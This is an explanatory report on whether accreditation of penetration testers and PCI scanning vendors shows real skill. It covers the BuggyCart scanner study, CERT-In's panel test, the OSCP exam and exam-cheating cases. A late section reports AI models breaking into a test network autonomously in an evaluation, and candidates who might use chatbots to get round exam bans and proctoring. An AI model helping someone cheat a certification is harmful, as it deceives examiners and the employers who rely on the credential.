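Businesses that take card payments must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). WithPCI's *11.3.2 External vulnerability scans are performed* reproduces the rule on external scans, which search for weaknesses over the internet, as an outside attacker would. After each quarterly scan by an approved scanning vendor (ASV), the business must fix what the vendor found and have the system scanned again until it passes. Businesses can meet some of the standard's requirements with methods of their own design, but they can't do so for this one.

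The rules on who may do a penetration test are much looser. WithPCI's *11.4.3 External penetration testing is performed* and WithPCI's *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed* give the same terms for both kinds of test. Besides the yearly test, the business needs one after any significant change. The tester can be an employee or an outsider, and must be qualified and organisationally independent, but is "not required to be a QSA or ASV". (A QSA, or Qualified Security Assessor, is an auditor approved by the council.)

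The card industry therefore tests the companies that run scans but leaves merchants to judge penetration testers for themselves. One likely reason is that scanners are easier to test. A scanner should give much the same result each time it scans the same network, whereas the result of a penetration test depends on who does it and how long they spend.

Merchants have to get these scans because their banks require them. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019) reports that no US federal law imposes the card standard, although Nevada, Minnesota and Washington refer to it in state law. A merchant sends its bank the scan results and a self-assessment questionnaire to keep its account, and a card brand may fine it if breaking the rules leads to a breach. Anyone may sell a scan without ASV approval, but a scan meets the requirement only if it is done by a company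 on the council's list.

Only merchants with more than about a million card transactions a year may also need an on-site audit. For the rest, the scan is the main outside check, and it covers little of the standard. Rahaman and colleagues judged that a scanner could verify the answers to 31 of the 340 questions in the longest questionnaire for merchants.

To pass, a system must have no vulnerability ranked medium or high (a CVSS score of 4.0 or more). Qualys' *Reasons for PCI Compliance Status* lists flaws that fail a system automatically, including cross-site scripting and SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. But the PCI Security Standards Council tells vendors not to fail a system for a flaw that would only let an attacker knock it offline, even if they consider the risk high. A pass therefore depends on whether the scanner finds a flaw and whether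 the vendor then counts it as a failure.

### How a company gets onto the list

To apply, a company submits its business licence, proof of insurance, a signed agreement and a fee. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Qualification Requirements for Approved Scanning Vendors* (2017, since updated) also required two client references from the previous 12 months. It barred vendors from scanning any company they controlled or had invested in. If a client used the vendor's own firewall or other security product, the vendor had to disclose this in a document attached to the scan report. A vendor that recommended its own product as a fix had to mention alternatives.

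At least two employees must qualify as well. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Approved Scanning Vendor (ASV) Qualification* requires them to have three years of experience in information security, including one in scanning or penetration testing, and either a recognised certificate or two more years of experience. They take a five-hour online course, which costs $1,500, and then a multiple-choice exam with a pass mark of 75%. They must requalify every 12 months with a shorter exam, taken remotely and unsupervised. The course mostly covers the card industry's rules, the scope of a scan and how to report the results, so a pass is better evidence that someone knows the programme than that they can find flaws.

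The laboratory test is the main hurdle. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Become an ASV* describes it in stages:

1. A council representative plays the part of a client on the telephone, to see whether the vendor can work out which systems to scan.
2. The vendor scans the test network over the internet. The network imitates a typical client's and contains planted vulnerabilities and configuration mistakes.
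3. The vendor writes a summary for executives and a detailed technical report.
4. The representative holds a second call to discuss the results, and then evaluates the scan and the reports.

A vendor that fails learns where it fell short and can pay to try again. After three failures, the council may make it wait or refuse to test it again. Under the 2017 agreement, independent laboratories ran the tests, and the council could not change their technical findings. A vendor could appeal only if it had failed for reasons outside its control, such as a delay at the laboratory.

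*Become an ASV* does not state the pass mark, and the 2017 agreement made test results confidential. A merchant can see that a vendor passed, but not which of the flaws planted in the test it missed.

The council approves a particular "scan solution", which includes the tool, the procedures and the work of the staff who interpret the results. A vendor may sell other scans, but they do not count towards the quarterly requirement. A vendor that significantly changes its approved solution must tell the council, which can order a new test.

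### What happens when a vendor fails its yearly test

To stay on the list, a vendor must pass the laboratory test again each year, pay its fees, keep its staff's training up to date and have satisfactory feedback from clients. The 2017 requirements set out what happens if a vendor does not pass the test on time.

| Days after the yearly deadline | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 30 | The vendor's entry on the public list turns red |
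| 90 | The council removes the vendor from the list |
| 120 | Last day to return by passing the test, without a new application |

During the red stage, which the council calls remediation, a vendor can normally keep scanning for clients, so a tool that has failed its test could produce valid scans for up to three months after the deadline. A vendor removed for another reason, such as poor service or cheating in an exam, must usually wait six months before reapplying.

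A merchant cannot tell from a red entry whether the vendor missed serious flaws or paid a fee late. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Approved Scanning Vendors* says that a vendor may be in remediation for breaking any of the requirements, and it refers questions to the vendor. The council adds that its approval is not an endorsement of a vendor or its business practices.

The council can also examine vendors' real work. Under the 2017 requirements, vendors had to keep their logs and scan results for at least three years and hand them over on request. The council could audit a vendor at any time and charge it for a site visit. These checks were at the council's discretion, unlike the NCSC's random sampling of CHECK reports throughout the year.

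### A shop with 35 planted flaws

Rahaman and colleagues wanted to know how well vendors scanned for paying customers. They built BuggyCart, a working online shop based on OpenCart, software that real merchants use. It had product pages, customer accounts, a shopping cart and a checkout connected to a dummy payment service. They planted 35 flaws in it:

- 14 in network security, such as a database open to the internet and an expired security certificate
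- 7 in the server's software and settings
- 8 in the web application, including two SQL injection flaws and one cross-site scripting flaw
- 6 in storage, such as unencrypted card numbers in the database.

An external scan cannot detect how a shop stores its data, so no vendor could fairly be expected to find the six storage flaws. The other 29 flaws were in scope, and the researchers read the rules as requiring a merchant to fix 26 of them before it could pass.

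They then ordered scans under the shop's name, as any merchant would. They chose approved vendors that seemed reputable and affordable, and added two companies that sold card industry scans without the council's approval. Two approved vendors failed to give a price, which left six scanners, four of them approved. Two of the approved vendors used the same scanning infrastructure, and the researchers reported a single set of results for both.

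Each scanner first examined the shop with every flaw in place. The researchers then fixed only what the vendor required and ordered another scan, repeating this until the shop passed. The first scan measured how many flaws the scanner could find, and the last showed which flaws a merchant could leave unfixed and still be certified.

### What the scanners found and what they let pass

Some vendors' terms forbid customers to publish test results, so the researchers numbered the scanners instead of naming them. The table gives yearly prices, which for Scanners 3 and 6 are the total of twelve monthly or four quarterly payments. The fifth column counts flaws that the scanner reported but the vendor allowed to remain, even though the rules required the merchant to fix them.

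| Scanner | Approved | Price per year | Found, of 29 | Found but wrongly let pass | Left in the certified shop, of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 | 21 (72%) | 0 | 7 (24%) |
| 1 and 4 | Yes | $2,995 and $495 | 17 (59%) | 5 | 18 (62%) |
| 5 | Yes | $250 | 16 (55%) | 1 | 15 (52%) |
| 6 | No | $236 | 16 (55%) | 5 | 20 (69%) |
| 3 | No | $804 | 7 (24%) | 2 | 25 (86%) |

The last column uses the paper's totals. Counting the rows in its detailed table gives one more remaining flaw for every scanner except Scanner 6. The fifth column comes from the same rows, excluding one on firewall detection that the paper's totals also seem to omit.

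If the shared infrastructure counts once, the approved scanners found 62% of the flaws on average and the unapproved ones 40%. But the best unapproved scanner found as many as the weakest approved one, and the unapproved group's low average is mostly due to Scanner 3. Rahaman and colleagues declined to conclude that unapproved scanners were worse, because they had tested so few. They also picked approved vendors that looked good from the 97 on the council's list, so the others may have been weaker. Five sets of results are too few to show that the council's test predicts how well a vendor will scan.

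Price was no better a guide to scan quality. Scanner 1 cost six times as much as Scanner 4 but ran on the same infrastructure. The cheapest scanner found more than twice as many flaws as one that cost over three times as much.

Scanner 2 found two of the eight flaws in the shop's web application, and the other scanners found none. They all missed both SQL injection flaws and the cross-site scripting flaw, although a site with either kind of flaw should automatically fail. Each scanner sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, many of them attempts to find such flaws. Four general-purpose website scanners did little better on the flaws that the card industry scanners had missed. One found one of the SQL injection flaws, and another detected that the shop sent passwords without encryption. The misses probably had more to do with the limits of automated scanning at the time than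 with careless vendors.

The open database is harder to excuse, because every scanner detected that anyone on the internet could connect to it, which the council's guide treats as an automatic failure. Only the vendors of Scanners 2 and 5 made the researchers fix it. The other vendors listed it as a minor or informational point and certified the shop anyway.

Strict scanning has drawbacks too. The shop's currency menu caused Scanner 2 to report an SQL injection flaw that did not exist, and the researchers had to rewrite harmless code before the shop could pass. A real merchant would have had to pay a developer to do this, and might have looked for a less demanding vendor the following year.

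The paper is inconsistent in places. According to its introduction, no approved scanner found the shop's weakness to cross-site request forgery, but in the detailed results, Scanner 2 found it. According to the abstract, all six scanners broke the council's guidelines, but the body of the paper puts the number at five. The difference seems to depend on what counts as a breach. Five scanners reported flaws that should have failed the shop and then passed it. Scanner 2 did not do that, but it missed other flaws that should have led to a failure. All six scanners certified the shop despite its serious weaknesses.

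The paper also treats support for TLS 1.0, an outdated form of encryption, as a flaw merchants need not fix. But the council's guide made early versions of TLS an automatic failure, according to a passage quoted by Obolenskiy (2019) in *PCI &amp; SSL/Early TLS QIDs 38601, 42366*. All the approved scanners found this flaw and neither of the unapproved ones did, so the paper slightly understates the approved scanners' advantage on flaws that merchants had to fix to pass.

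The same researchers ran a gentler scan of their own on 1,203 real websites that took card payments and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have made them fail. This is weaker evidence about the vendors, because the researchers assumed, but could not confirm, that most of the sites had passed an approved scan. Some sites may have changed since their last scan, and some banks may not have checked the results. The figure also depends heavily on one flaw, the lack of an integrity check on scripts loaded from elsewhere, which affected 63% of the sites. Still, 59 sites had a database port open to the internet, the same mistake that most vendors had let pass on BuggyCart.

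### Why a laboratory pass may not carry over to clients

The four approved vendors had all met the council's requirements, yet they certified a shop with many flaws. Nobody outside the programme knows how they scored in the laboratory test, so the study cannot show that any of them did worse for clients than in the test. They may have passed because the laboratory's flaws were easier to find or the pass mark was low. There are also several ways for a vendor to do well in the test and then scan leniently for clients.

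The simplest way for a vendor to change a scan's result is through the scanner's settings. A scanner first detects a flaw, and the vendor's rules then determine whether it counts as a failure. The vendor can change those rules without changing what the scanner detects. In March 2019, Obolenskiy announced on the blog of the scanning company Qualys that two encryption weaknesses would count as failures from 1 May. The council's guide already required this, and merchants had been due to abandon the old encryption by the end of June 2018. Nothing suggests bad faith, but a merchant's result could change overnight because a vendor reclassified a weakness.

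A vendor also knows when the council is testing it, because it receives the date and details of the test network in advance. It could therefore use slower, more thorough settings or ask its best analyst to review the results. If the council reused the same flaws, vendors could tune their tools to those flaws without getting better at finding others. The BuggyCart orders, by contrast, looked like routine business. The scans ran automatically, and the researchers saw no sign of human involvement, although the 2017 agreement required a qualified employee to supervise every aspect of a client's scan.

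A strict vendor also risks losing customers, because merchants pay for the scans and usually want to pass. Client feedback is a poor safeguard, since a merchant that passes easily has little reason to complain. The council could counter this by ordering scans in secret, as the researchers did. They paid only $1,198 in fees for the whole BuggyCart exercise, partly because two vendors offered free trials.

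### The council's response and what has changed

Rahaman and colleagues sent their paper to the council in May 2019. An experienced council member told them that the council had passed it to the companies that ran its laboratory tests. The council said that stopping vendors from gaming the test was already a priority, and that the laboratories constantly changed their networks and flaws. It also said it regularly warned vendors or removed them from the list after complaints from clients. It agreed with the researchers that some flaws are hard to test for from outside, because a scanner must not disrupt a working shop.

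Changing the flaws in the test makes it harder to prepare for, but doesn't stop a vendor from finding a client's flaw and passing the client anyway. Catching this requires checking clients' scans. Merchants' banks receive the results, but the council told the researchers that banks and card brands needed efficient, automatic ways to inspect them.

Since then, the PCI Security Standards Council has required more merchants to get the scans. Under version 4 of the card standard, even small merchants that redirect customers to another company's payment page need an approved vendor to scan the redirecting site. The council made the change because criminals were breaking into such merchants' systems "at alarming rates". If the housing association in the earlier example took rent by card this way, an attacker who controlled its site could send tenants to a fake payment page. The scan may catch outdated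 server software that would let the attacker in, but the 2019 scanners were worst at finding flaws in a site's own code.

The BuggyCart figures are not a reliable measure of scans in 2026, because vendors have had years to improve their tools. The researchers published the shop's code, so others could repeat the experiment, but no later public trial of the same kind seems to exist.

### India's practical test for audit firms

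India's government applies the same idea to penetration-testing firms. The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) keeps a panel of firms that may audit the security of government bodies and other organisations. Some critical organisations are legally required to choose a firm from the panel. In guidelines issued in January 2020, CERT-In (2020) described four steps for new applicants:

1. The firm submits details of its last five audits and two real audit reports. CERT-In does not accept sample reports.
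2. It tests two virtual machines with planted flaws on its own premises.
3. It attacks a second set of planted flaws online.
4. Its testers meet a technical committee, which may ask them to explain the flaws and how to exploit them.

A firm must report at least 90% of the flaws on CERT-In's master list in each practical test. It gets two attempts at each test, and if it fails both, it must wait a year. CERT-In weights all flaws equally, regardless of severity, and doesn't limit how many a firm can report. A pass is valid for three years, whereas the card industry tests its vendors every year.

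A court case shows that an established firm can fail the test. Trusted Info Systems had been on CERT-In's panel since 2016 and took the online test to renew its place. It found 13 of 20 planted flaws (65%) in September 2020 and scored 70% in January 2021. The firm sued, arguing that it had reported 382 vulnerabilities on its first attempt and that CERT-In had marked it down for missing two operating-system flaws outside the agreed scope. Even with credit for both flaws, it would have scored 75% on that attempt, below the 90% needed to pass.

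The firm also wanted to see the master list. CERT-In replied that it renewed its test systems only every three years, so anyone with the list could pass. In *Trusted Info Systems Private Limited vs Indian Computer Emergency Response Team* (Prasad, 2023), the Delhi High Court accepted this and dismissed the case. The judge found no evidence of bias and left the technical marking to the experts, so the ruling does not settle whether the test was good. The secrecy protects the test, but it makes it hard for a failed firm to learn from its mistakes or for anyone else to check that the flaws were fair. Three years is also a long time to keep a test secret, because every firm that takes it sees the systems and its staff may later join a competitor.

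Most of the list came from weaknesses that CERT-In had seen in earlier government audits, which should make the test closer to real work than one built from textbook examples. The test also covers a firm's people along with its tools, so a firm may do well because of two or three excellent testers who never work on an ordinary client's audit. As a partial safeguard, CERT-In can send an expert to watch an audit. It can also make a firm take another practical test before the three years are up if a client complains about the firm's competence.

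## What does a practical exam such as the OSCP show about a tester?

A firm can pass CERT-In's practical test by assigning its best people to it. An exam for individuals avoids this problem because the credential belongs to the person who took it. The best-known practical exam in penetration testing is the Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP), which the training company OffSec runs. Candidates have a day to break into a small network with planted flaws and another day to write up how they did it.

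### A day in the lab

According to OffSec's *OSCP+ Exam Guide* (2020, updated August 2026), the exam has no prerequisites and lasts 23 hours and 45 minutes, including time to eat and sleep. The candidate connects over the internet to six machines that nobody else is using.

Three of the machines are standalone. The candidate earns 10 points for getting into each one as an ordinary user and another 10 for gaining full control of it. The other three run Active Directory, the Microsoft system many organisations use to manage staff accounts and computers. On these, the candidate starts with a working username and password, as an attacker would after stealing them from an employee. The pass mark is 70 out of 100.

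To prove each step, the candidate opens a text file on the machine and takes a screenshot that shows the file's contents and the machine's network address. The candidate then has 24 hours to upload a report that would let a competent reader repeat every attack. OffSec sends a pass or fail result within ten working days.

OffSec wants to know whether candidates can find and exploit flaws themselves, so it bans vulnerability scanners such as Nessus, tools that exploit flaws automatically, paid software and AI chatbots from the exam. Candidates may use Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attacks, against only one machine.

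The table shows how a candidate could pass with no points to spare.

| Target | Points available | What the candidate achieved | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Directory, two office computers | 20 | Control of both | 20 |
| Active Directory, main server | 20 | Control | 20 |
| Stand-alone machine A | 20 | Access as an ordinary user | 10 |
| Stand-alone machine B | 20 | Access as an ordinary user | 10 |
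| Stand-alone machine C | 20 | Access as an ordinary user | 10 |
| Total | 100 | | 70 |

This candidate passes without gaining full control of any stand-alone machine. Someone who fully controlled all three but earned no points on Active Directory would score 60 and fail. Since OffSec reports only a pass or fail, an employer cannot tell where a successful candidate was weak.

A candidate can also do well on the machines and still fail because of a careless report. If the candidate in the table forgets the screenshot for machine C, OffSec awards no points for that machine and does not accept late evidence, so the score falls to 60. OffSec's breakdown of the exam by subject gives documenting findings a weight of 33%, more than identifying vulnerabilities (12%) and exploiting systems (11%) combined. The report earns no points of its own, so the 33% presumably reflects how many points a candidate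 can lose by writing a bad one.

### One credential for life and another for three years

Since November 2024, everyone who passes the exam has earned both the OSCP, which OffSec treats as valid for life, and the OSCP+, which expires after three years. At the time of the change, the exam cost $1,699 when bought on its own, with two attempts included.

Holders can renew the OSCP+ by taking a recertification exam in the six months before it expires or by passing another qualifying OffSec exam. They can also earn 120 continuing education credits, which OffSec awards for its own courses and labs, outside learning and contributions to the security community. A current OSCP+ shows that its holder has stayed active, but not necessarily that anyone has tested them again. CHECK is stricter because its testers have to retake their technical exam. A buyer who sees only "OSCP" on a tester's CV should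 ask when the tester passed.

### What the exam samples and what it leaves out

The exam covers the middle of a penetration test well. Candidates have a day to break into several machines, gain more privileges, and use what they learn on one computer to reach another, which nobody can do by memorising definitions. The tester on the housing association's website did something similar when they changed a request number, found a stray password, and then reached the whole database.

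However, the OSCP awards points for access, so a candidate who finds one way into a machine scores the same as someone who finds three. A score of 70 therefore does not mean that the candidate found 70% of the flaws. A client wants to know about every way in, because an attacker could use any that remain. CERT-In's test is closer to what a client needs in this respect, since it counts the flaws that a firm reports.

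Candidates also know that every machine can be broken into, so they have good reason to keep trying. A tester on a real job may spend two days on a well-built system and has to decide when to give up and look elsewhere.

Much of a tester's judgement concerns things that OffSec has already settled for the candidate:

- **Scoping.** OffSec chooses the targets. Nobody has to ask a client what worries them most or explain that they have asked for the wrong test.
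- **Knowing when to stop.** The aim is always full control. On a real job, the tester might have to stop at the first sign of personal data.
- **Care with live systems.** A candidate who breaks a machine can restore it by clicking a button, up to 24 times, and can have that limit reset once. A tester who crashes a hospital's booking system cannot.
- **Unfamiliar technology.** The targets run Windows and Linux. A pass is little evidence about someone's ability to test industrial equipment.

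The exam report is also only partly realistic. OffSec requires a precise account of each attack, which helps a client's technical staff reproduce the problem, but managers also need to know which weakness matters most to their organisation and what to fix first.

Some exam bodies try to cover more of the job. The Cyber Scheme's *CSTL INF syllabus 2026* (2026), for an exam that CHECK team leaders can use, includes presenting results and preparing a clean computer so that one client's data does not end up in another client's test. CREST's *TOP TIPS* (2024) acknowledges that its practical exam takes place in "an artificial environment" and under time limits.

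OffSec (2021) found that students who broke into more machines in its training labs were more likely to pass the exam, and it added recently retired exam machines to those labs. The extra practice may have made students better testers, or more familiar with the kind of puzzle OffSec sets. It is also possible that keener students practised more and would have been more likely to pass anyway.

### Multiple-choice exams and the view of employers

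A multiple-choice exam can cover far more topics in an hour than a practical one, including the law and how to scope a test, and a computer can mark it. But a candidate may recognise the right answer without being able to carry out the attack. When OffSec introduced remote supervision, it argued in *Offensive Security Online Exam Proctoring* (2018) that most multiple-choice certificates do not guarantee technical ability. OffSec has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells practical exams, but CREST takes a similar view.

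An exam can combine written and practical parts. For its specialist exam in simulated attacks, CREST (2022) used multiple-choice questions, longer written answers and a practical at one of its own centres. In the written questions, an examiner can ask what a candidate would do if a client's server began to fail, a situation that would be expensive to stage in a lab.

Employers value the OSCP mainly for junior jobs. SpecterOps' *Getting the Most Value Out of the OSCP* (2025) describes it as widely recognised for entry-level consulting roles. It appears in so many job advertisements that people jokingly call it "the LSAT for hackers". The comparison fits because the LSAT is an admission test for American law schools, not a licence to practise law.

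Official recognition of the OSCP is narrower. CREST accepts it for a "defensible" test, but the certification does not count towards CHECK. In 2018, OffSec advised that employers and clients should be able to test a holder's skills for themselves.

### The CREST exam leak

In August 2020, someone posted files about CREST's exams to GitHub and Dropbox. Many carried the branding of NCC Group, a large testing firm and CREST member. The files included multiple-choice questions with answers and, according to Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data*, a note offering a "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time".

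CREST changed some of its exams and appointed an investigator with no previous connection to CREST, NCC Group or the security industry. Muncaster's *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* gives the fullest account of the year-long inquiry. The investigator reviewed about 400 files, found worrying content in 25 of them and interviewed 22 people in confidence. CREST concluded that NCC Group employees and candidates had broken its code of conduct and their non-disclosure agreements on two occasions between 2012 and 2014. One employee had improperly discussed the exams, and someone else had written notes based on them.

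CREST held NCC Group "vicariously responsible", meaning answerable for its employees' actions. It imposed new security and process requirements on the firm but did not expel it. PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* reports that nobody established who posted the files.

NCC Group (2021) accepted the requirements and said it had already improved its processes. It stressed that the inquiry had found no evidence that the firm knew about or condoned the breaches, that the breaches continued after 2014, or that any of its candidates gained an unfair advantage.

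The last of these findings is hard for an outsider to assess. CREST saw no anomalies in the firm's exam results, but a large firm with good training might have high pass rates anyway. Vumetric's *CREST* (2020) also reports CREST's assurance that it had retired the leaked parts of its exams between June 2018 and July 2020. If the notes dated from 2014 or earlier, some could have helped candidates for at least four years.

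Vumetric's *CREST president Ian Glover to retire after 13 years* (2021) repeats a report in The Register that numerous former NCC staff described an internal culture of coaching candidates. According to Vumetric's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021), CREST declined to publish the investigator's full report because it had promised contributors confidentiality. Outsiders therefore cannot check how the investigator weighed such claims.

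A panel of NCC Group's industry peers, elected by CREST's members, decided what to recommend. CREST's UK chair, a director at NCC Group, took no part. The SANS Institute, another certification body, would not discuss the case but told Muncaster that outside organisations should accredit and regularly audit bodies that set exams.

The case also shows that an employer may benefit when its staff pass, even if they lack the skills. A firm needs qualified people to win some contracts, and it loses time and money when they fail exams. CREST responded by giving members clearer guidance on training and requiring them to make declarations about their training material.

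### Cheating on the OSCP

Candidates cheat on the OSCP too, although OffSec has not said how many. In January 2019, someone published solutions to several exam machines, claiming that many candidates bought walkthroughs online and that OffSec had ignored earlier warnings. OffSec replied in *Cheating Attempts and the OSCP* (2019) that it had withdrawn the leaked machines and added new ones. It acknowledged that some people had obtained the certificate by cheating.

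A leaked walkthrough is especially useful in this kind of exam because there are only a few targets. The solution to one stand-alone OSCP machine is worth 20 points, while a leaked multiple-choice question might be worth one mark in a hundred.

OffSec sometimes changes an exam machine's flaws but keeps its appearance, so that a candidate with an old walkthrough follows steps that no longer work. It also watches known sellers of walkthroughs instead of shutting them down, and rechecks old exams when it discovers a new way of cheating. Anyone it catches cheating loses all their OffSec certificates and is banned for life.

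Since 2018, OffSec's staff have also watched candidates through a webcam and a shared screen. Earlier candidates took the exam unsupervised, and their certificates are still valid. OffSec said these were worth as much as the new ones, although it had introduced supervision because attempts at cheating were increasing. OffSec's *What should I do if I encounter or suspect cheating* now asks people to report anyone who offers to take the exam for them.

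### What a pass proves when AI can do the work

A candidate could now have an AI model, rather than another person, take the exam for them. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The network had strong security controls and no planted route for an attacker. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

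The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a candidate using a public version might get less help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the network also had no security team watching it and that a setup error gave the models a head start. These caveats are important for judging the risk of attacks on real companies, but they matter less for exams. OSCP candidates don't face a security team either. They get a username and password for half of the machines, and every machine has a planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A model with these abilities could very probably pass in the time OffSec allows.

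OffSec bans chatbots from nearly all its exams, including the OSCP, because it regards them as third-party help and a way of leaking exam material. Candidates may still use search engines that display AI summaries. CyberDefenders' *Exam Rules and Conduct* contains a similar ban, as does *The no-LLM policy* of LakeCTF, a hacking contest. LakeCTF's organisers complain that the best way to win such contests is now to improve one's AI agents instead of one's own skills.

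OffSec's proctors may not be able to enforce a ban on chatbots. They see the candidate's screen and face, but a candidate could read a chatbot's suggestions from another device. In 2018, OffSec told candidates that having a phone in the room would not disqualify them, which was reasonable for an open-book exam when a phone could do little more than search the web. An exam taken at a centre that keeps phones out and controls the internet connection provides much better evidence of what someone can do unaided.

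Other exams allow AI. TCM Security's *AI Tools and Certification Exams* permits it if candidates explain in their reports where, why and how they used it, because professionals now use these tools at work. Candidates must still show their own understanding. But an examiner can judge that understanding only from the report, and a model can write a convincing explanation of an attack that the candidate does not understand.

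OffSec goes further in the OSAI, its exam for AI red teamers, by expecting candidates to use AI at every stage. It warns that those who don't will probably find the exam extremely hard. This is closer to how many testers now work, but a pass reflects the combined ability of a person and a model. To learn what the person adds, OffSec would need to measure how the model scores alone, and repeat this whenever a better model came out.

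If AI takes over more of finding and exploiting flaws, human testers will spend more time on what the OSCP leaves out, such as agreeing the scope, protecting live systems and deciding which results matter. Examiners could assess some of this by talking to candidates, as CERT-In's committee does with a firm's testers. An examiner could ask an OSCP candidate why they abandoned one line of attack, or what they would have done differently if the machine had held real patients' records. The interview would have to be in person, since a candidate on a video call could read out a chatbot's answers.

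## Do accredited or certified testers find more flaws?

The most direct test would be to give accredited and unaccredited testers the same system, with planted flaws, and count how many each group finds. No published study appears to have done this for CREST firms, CHECK firms or OSCP holders. The payment card trial with the fake online shop came closest, but it compared a handful of automated scanners rather than human testers.

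Knowles and colleagues reviewed the academic literature in 2016 and found no empirical review of how effective penetration testing was in practice. *LLMs as Hackers* (2023) still reported little empirical research on how testers do their work. Client confidentiality probably explains part of this gap. The bodies that hold exam results also sell the exams, so they have little to gain from a study that might show a pass means less than buyers assume.

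### What the industry thinks of its own schemes

Most of the people Knowles and colleagues interviewed thought the schemes had done a lot to make UK testing firms more professional. Firms often said they had adopted formal standards for managing quality and information security to get CREST or CHECK approval. This is reasonable evidence that accreditation changes how firms are run.

The study is much weaker evidence about how many flaws accredited testers find. Of the 32 providers in the study, 18 worked for CREST members and 10 for CHECK firms, so many of those praising the schemes had employers that had already passed them. Providers were happy with their own reports but described those of other firms as "shocking" and "appalling". The researchers did not compare the work of accredited and unaccredited firms, and they lacked the information to count how many interviewees held CREST or CHECK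 qualifications.

The researchers mainly asked whether penetration testing needs standardisation, and concluded that it does, but mostly at the beginning and end of a job. They recommended common definitions of services, so that two firms quoting for a "penetration test" would be offering the same thing, and guidelines for writing and auditing reports. They left the hands-on testing to the industry. Only nine of the 32 providers said they gave clients a command or script to reproduce a flaw, and only seven said they analysed root causes. A scheme could require both and check for them in the reports.

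### Ten professionals on one network

The best public data on how much testers differ comes from a trial designed to compare people with AI. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, paid ten professionals $2,000 each to test a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each tester had a student-level account and four days of access, and the researchers asked for at least ten hours of work. They recorded the testers' screens and checked every finding with the university's IT staff.

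The overall score in the table is the sum of points for severity and points for technical difficulty. Severity points range from 8 for a critical flaw to 1 for an informational one. The certificates come from the paper's appendix and may be incomplete for some testers. The dash means the tester's certificates are unknown.

| Tester | Valid findings | Severity points | Overall score | Certificates include |
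|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 13 | 44 | 111.4 | OSEP, OSWA, OSWP |
| P2 | 8 | 45 | 90.0 | – |
| P4 | 13 | 64 | 85.8 | GCIP, GICSP, GWAPT |
| P5 | 7 | 41 | 68.4 | OSCP, CBBH, CPTS |
| P3 | 7 | 39 | 65.0 | OSCP |
| P8 | 4 | 29 | 53.0 | CRTO |
| P9 | 5 | 24 | 48.0 | OSWE |
| P10 | 6 | 26 | 39.0 | CRTO |
| P6 | 3 | 18 | 26.4 | OSCP |
| P7 | 3 | 13 | 25.4 | OSCP, Pentest+ |

The most productive testers made more than four times as many valid findings as the least productive. The researchers found no correlation between success and the time each person spent actively typing. From the recordings, they concluded that weaker testers relied too much on automated tools without checking the output. The NCSC makes the same complaint about poor CHECK work.

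The testers also found different flaws. Together they made 69 valid findings, covering 49 distinct flaws. Most of the ten testers found the same two flaws, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. Even P1 and P4, who made 13 findings each, had no obvious overlap. One of the two common flaws, which eight testers found, was an unprotected remote-control device that gave access to Windows machines. P1, who came first, did not report it.

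If the network had contained only those 49 flaws, coverage would have been 27% for the best testers and 6% for the weakest. The real figures must be lower, because the network had other flaws. For example, an AI agent in the same trial broke into an old server that the human testers had abandoned when their browsers could not load its login page. A typical client should get better coverage, because these were short tests of a very large network and most commercial tests last one or two weeks. But a client who hires one tester is still likely to get a different list of flaws than another competent tester would have produced.

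The ranking depends heavily on how the researchers scored the work. P4 reported six critical flaws and P1 only one, but P1 finished well ahead because the scoring rewarded difficult attacks and gave little credit for flaws that a tester confirmed but did not exploit. The paper's detailed list would also raise P4's severity score from 64 to 72, enough to overtake P2. A client might reasonably have preferred P4's report to either of the others.

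### What the ten testers' certificates can tell us

Four of the ten testers are known to hold the OSCP, and they made seven, seven, three and three valid findings. Their average of five is below the whole group's 6.9, but this is not good evidence that OSCP holders are worse, because four testers picked at random from the ten would do as badly or worse about 12% of the time.

The study also had no uncertified comparison group. At least nine of the ten testers held some security certificate, and some of the higher scorers may also hold the OSCP. P1 had several other OffSec certificates and had studied the public part of the network before the test machine was ready. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests.

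In their appendix, they nevertheless call certifications "reliable competence indicators". They cite surveys in which 97% of IT decision-makers said certified staff added value, and figures showing that the OSCP is among the certificates employers want most. This is evidence that employers trust certificates. Employers may be right, but they find it about as hard to judge testers as clients do. None of these surveys counted the flaws that certified people found.

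### Is experience a better guide?

CREST describes its levels partly in hours of experience, and the guidance on CHECK's new titles uses years. An experiment published in 2013 gives some reason for caution about relying on experience. Researchers paid 30 web developers to read the code of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting. Nobody found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so a long list was not a sign of careful work. These results may not apply to penetration testing, because the participants were developers, not professional testers, and they read code instead of attacking a running system.

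A trial by XBOW, which sells an automated testing system, suggests that seniority matters. The company gave five professional penetration testers 40 hours to attempt 104 tasks with planted flaws. The most senior, a "principal" tester, solved 85% and the next most senior solved 59%. Only one person held each of those grades, so the gap may reflect differences between the two individuals more than between their grades. XBOW also had a commercial interest in the result, because its own system matched the principal's score.

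The two results are compatible. Firms promote people partly for being good at the job, so a senior title can reflect years of colleagues watching someone work. Years on a CV measure only time, so an accreditation scheme that counts hours relies on the weaker signal.

### A certificate that researchers could check

Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying the security of IT products, rather than testers, based on laboratory evaluations. *sec-certs* (2023) matched certified products with vulnerabilities found later. For most types of requirement it examined, stricter requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities.

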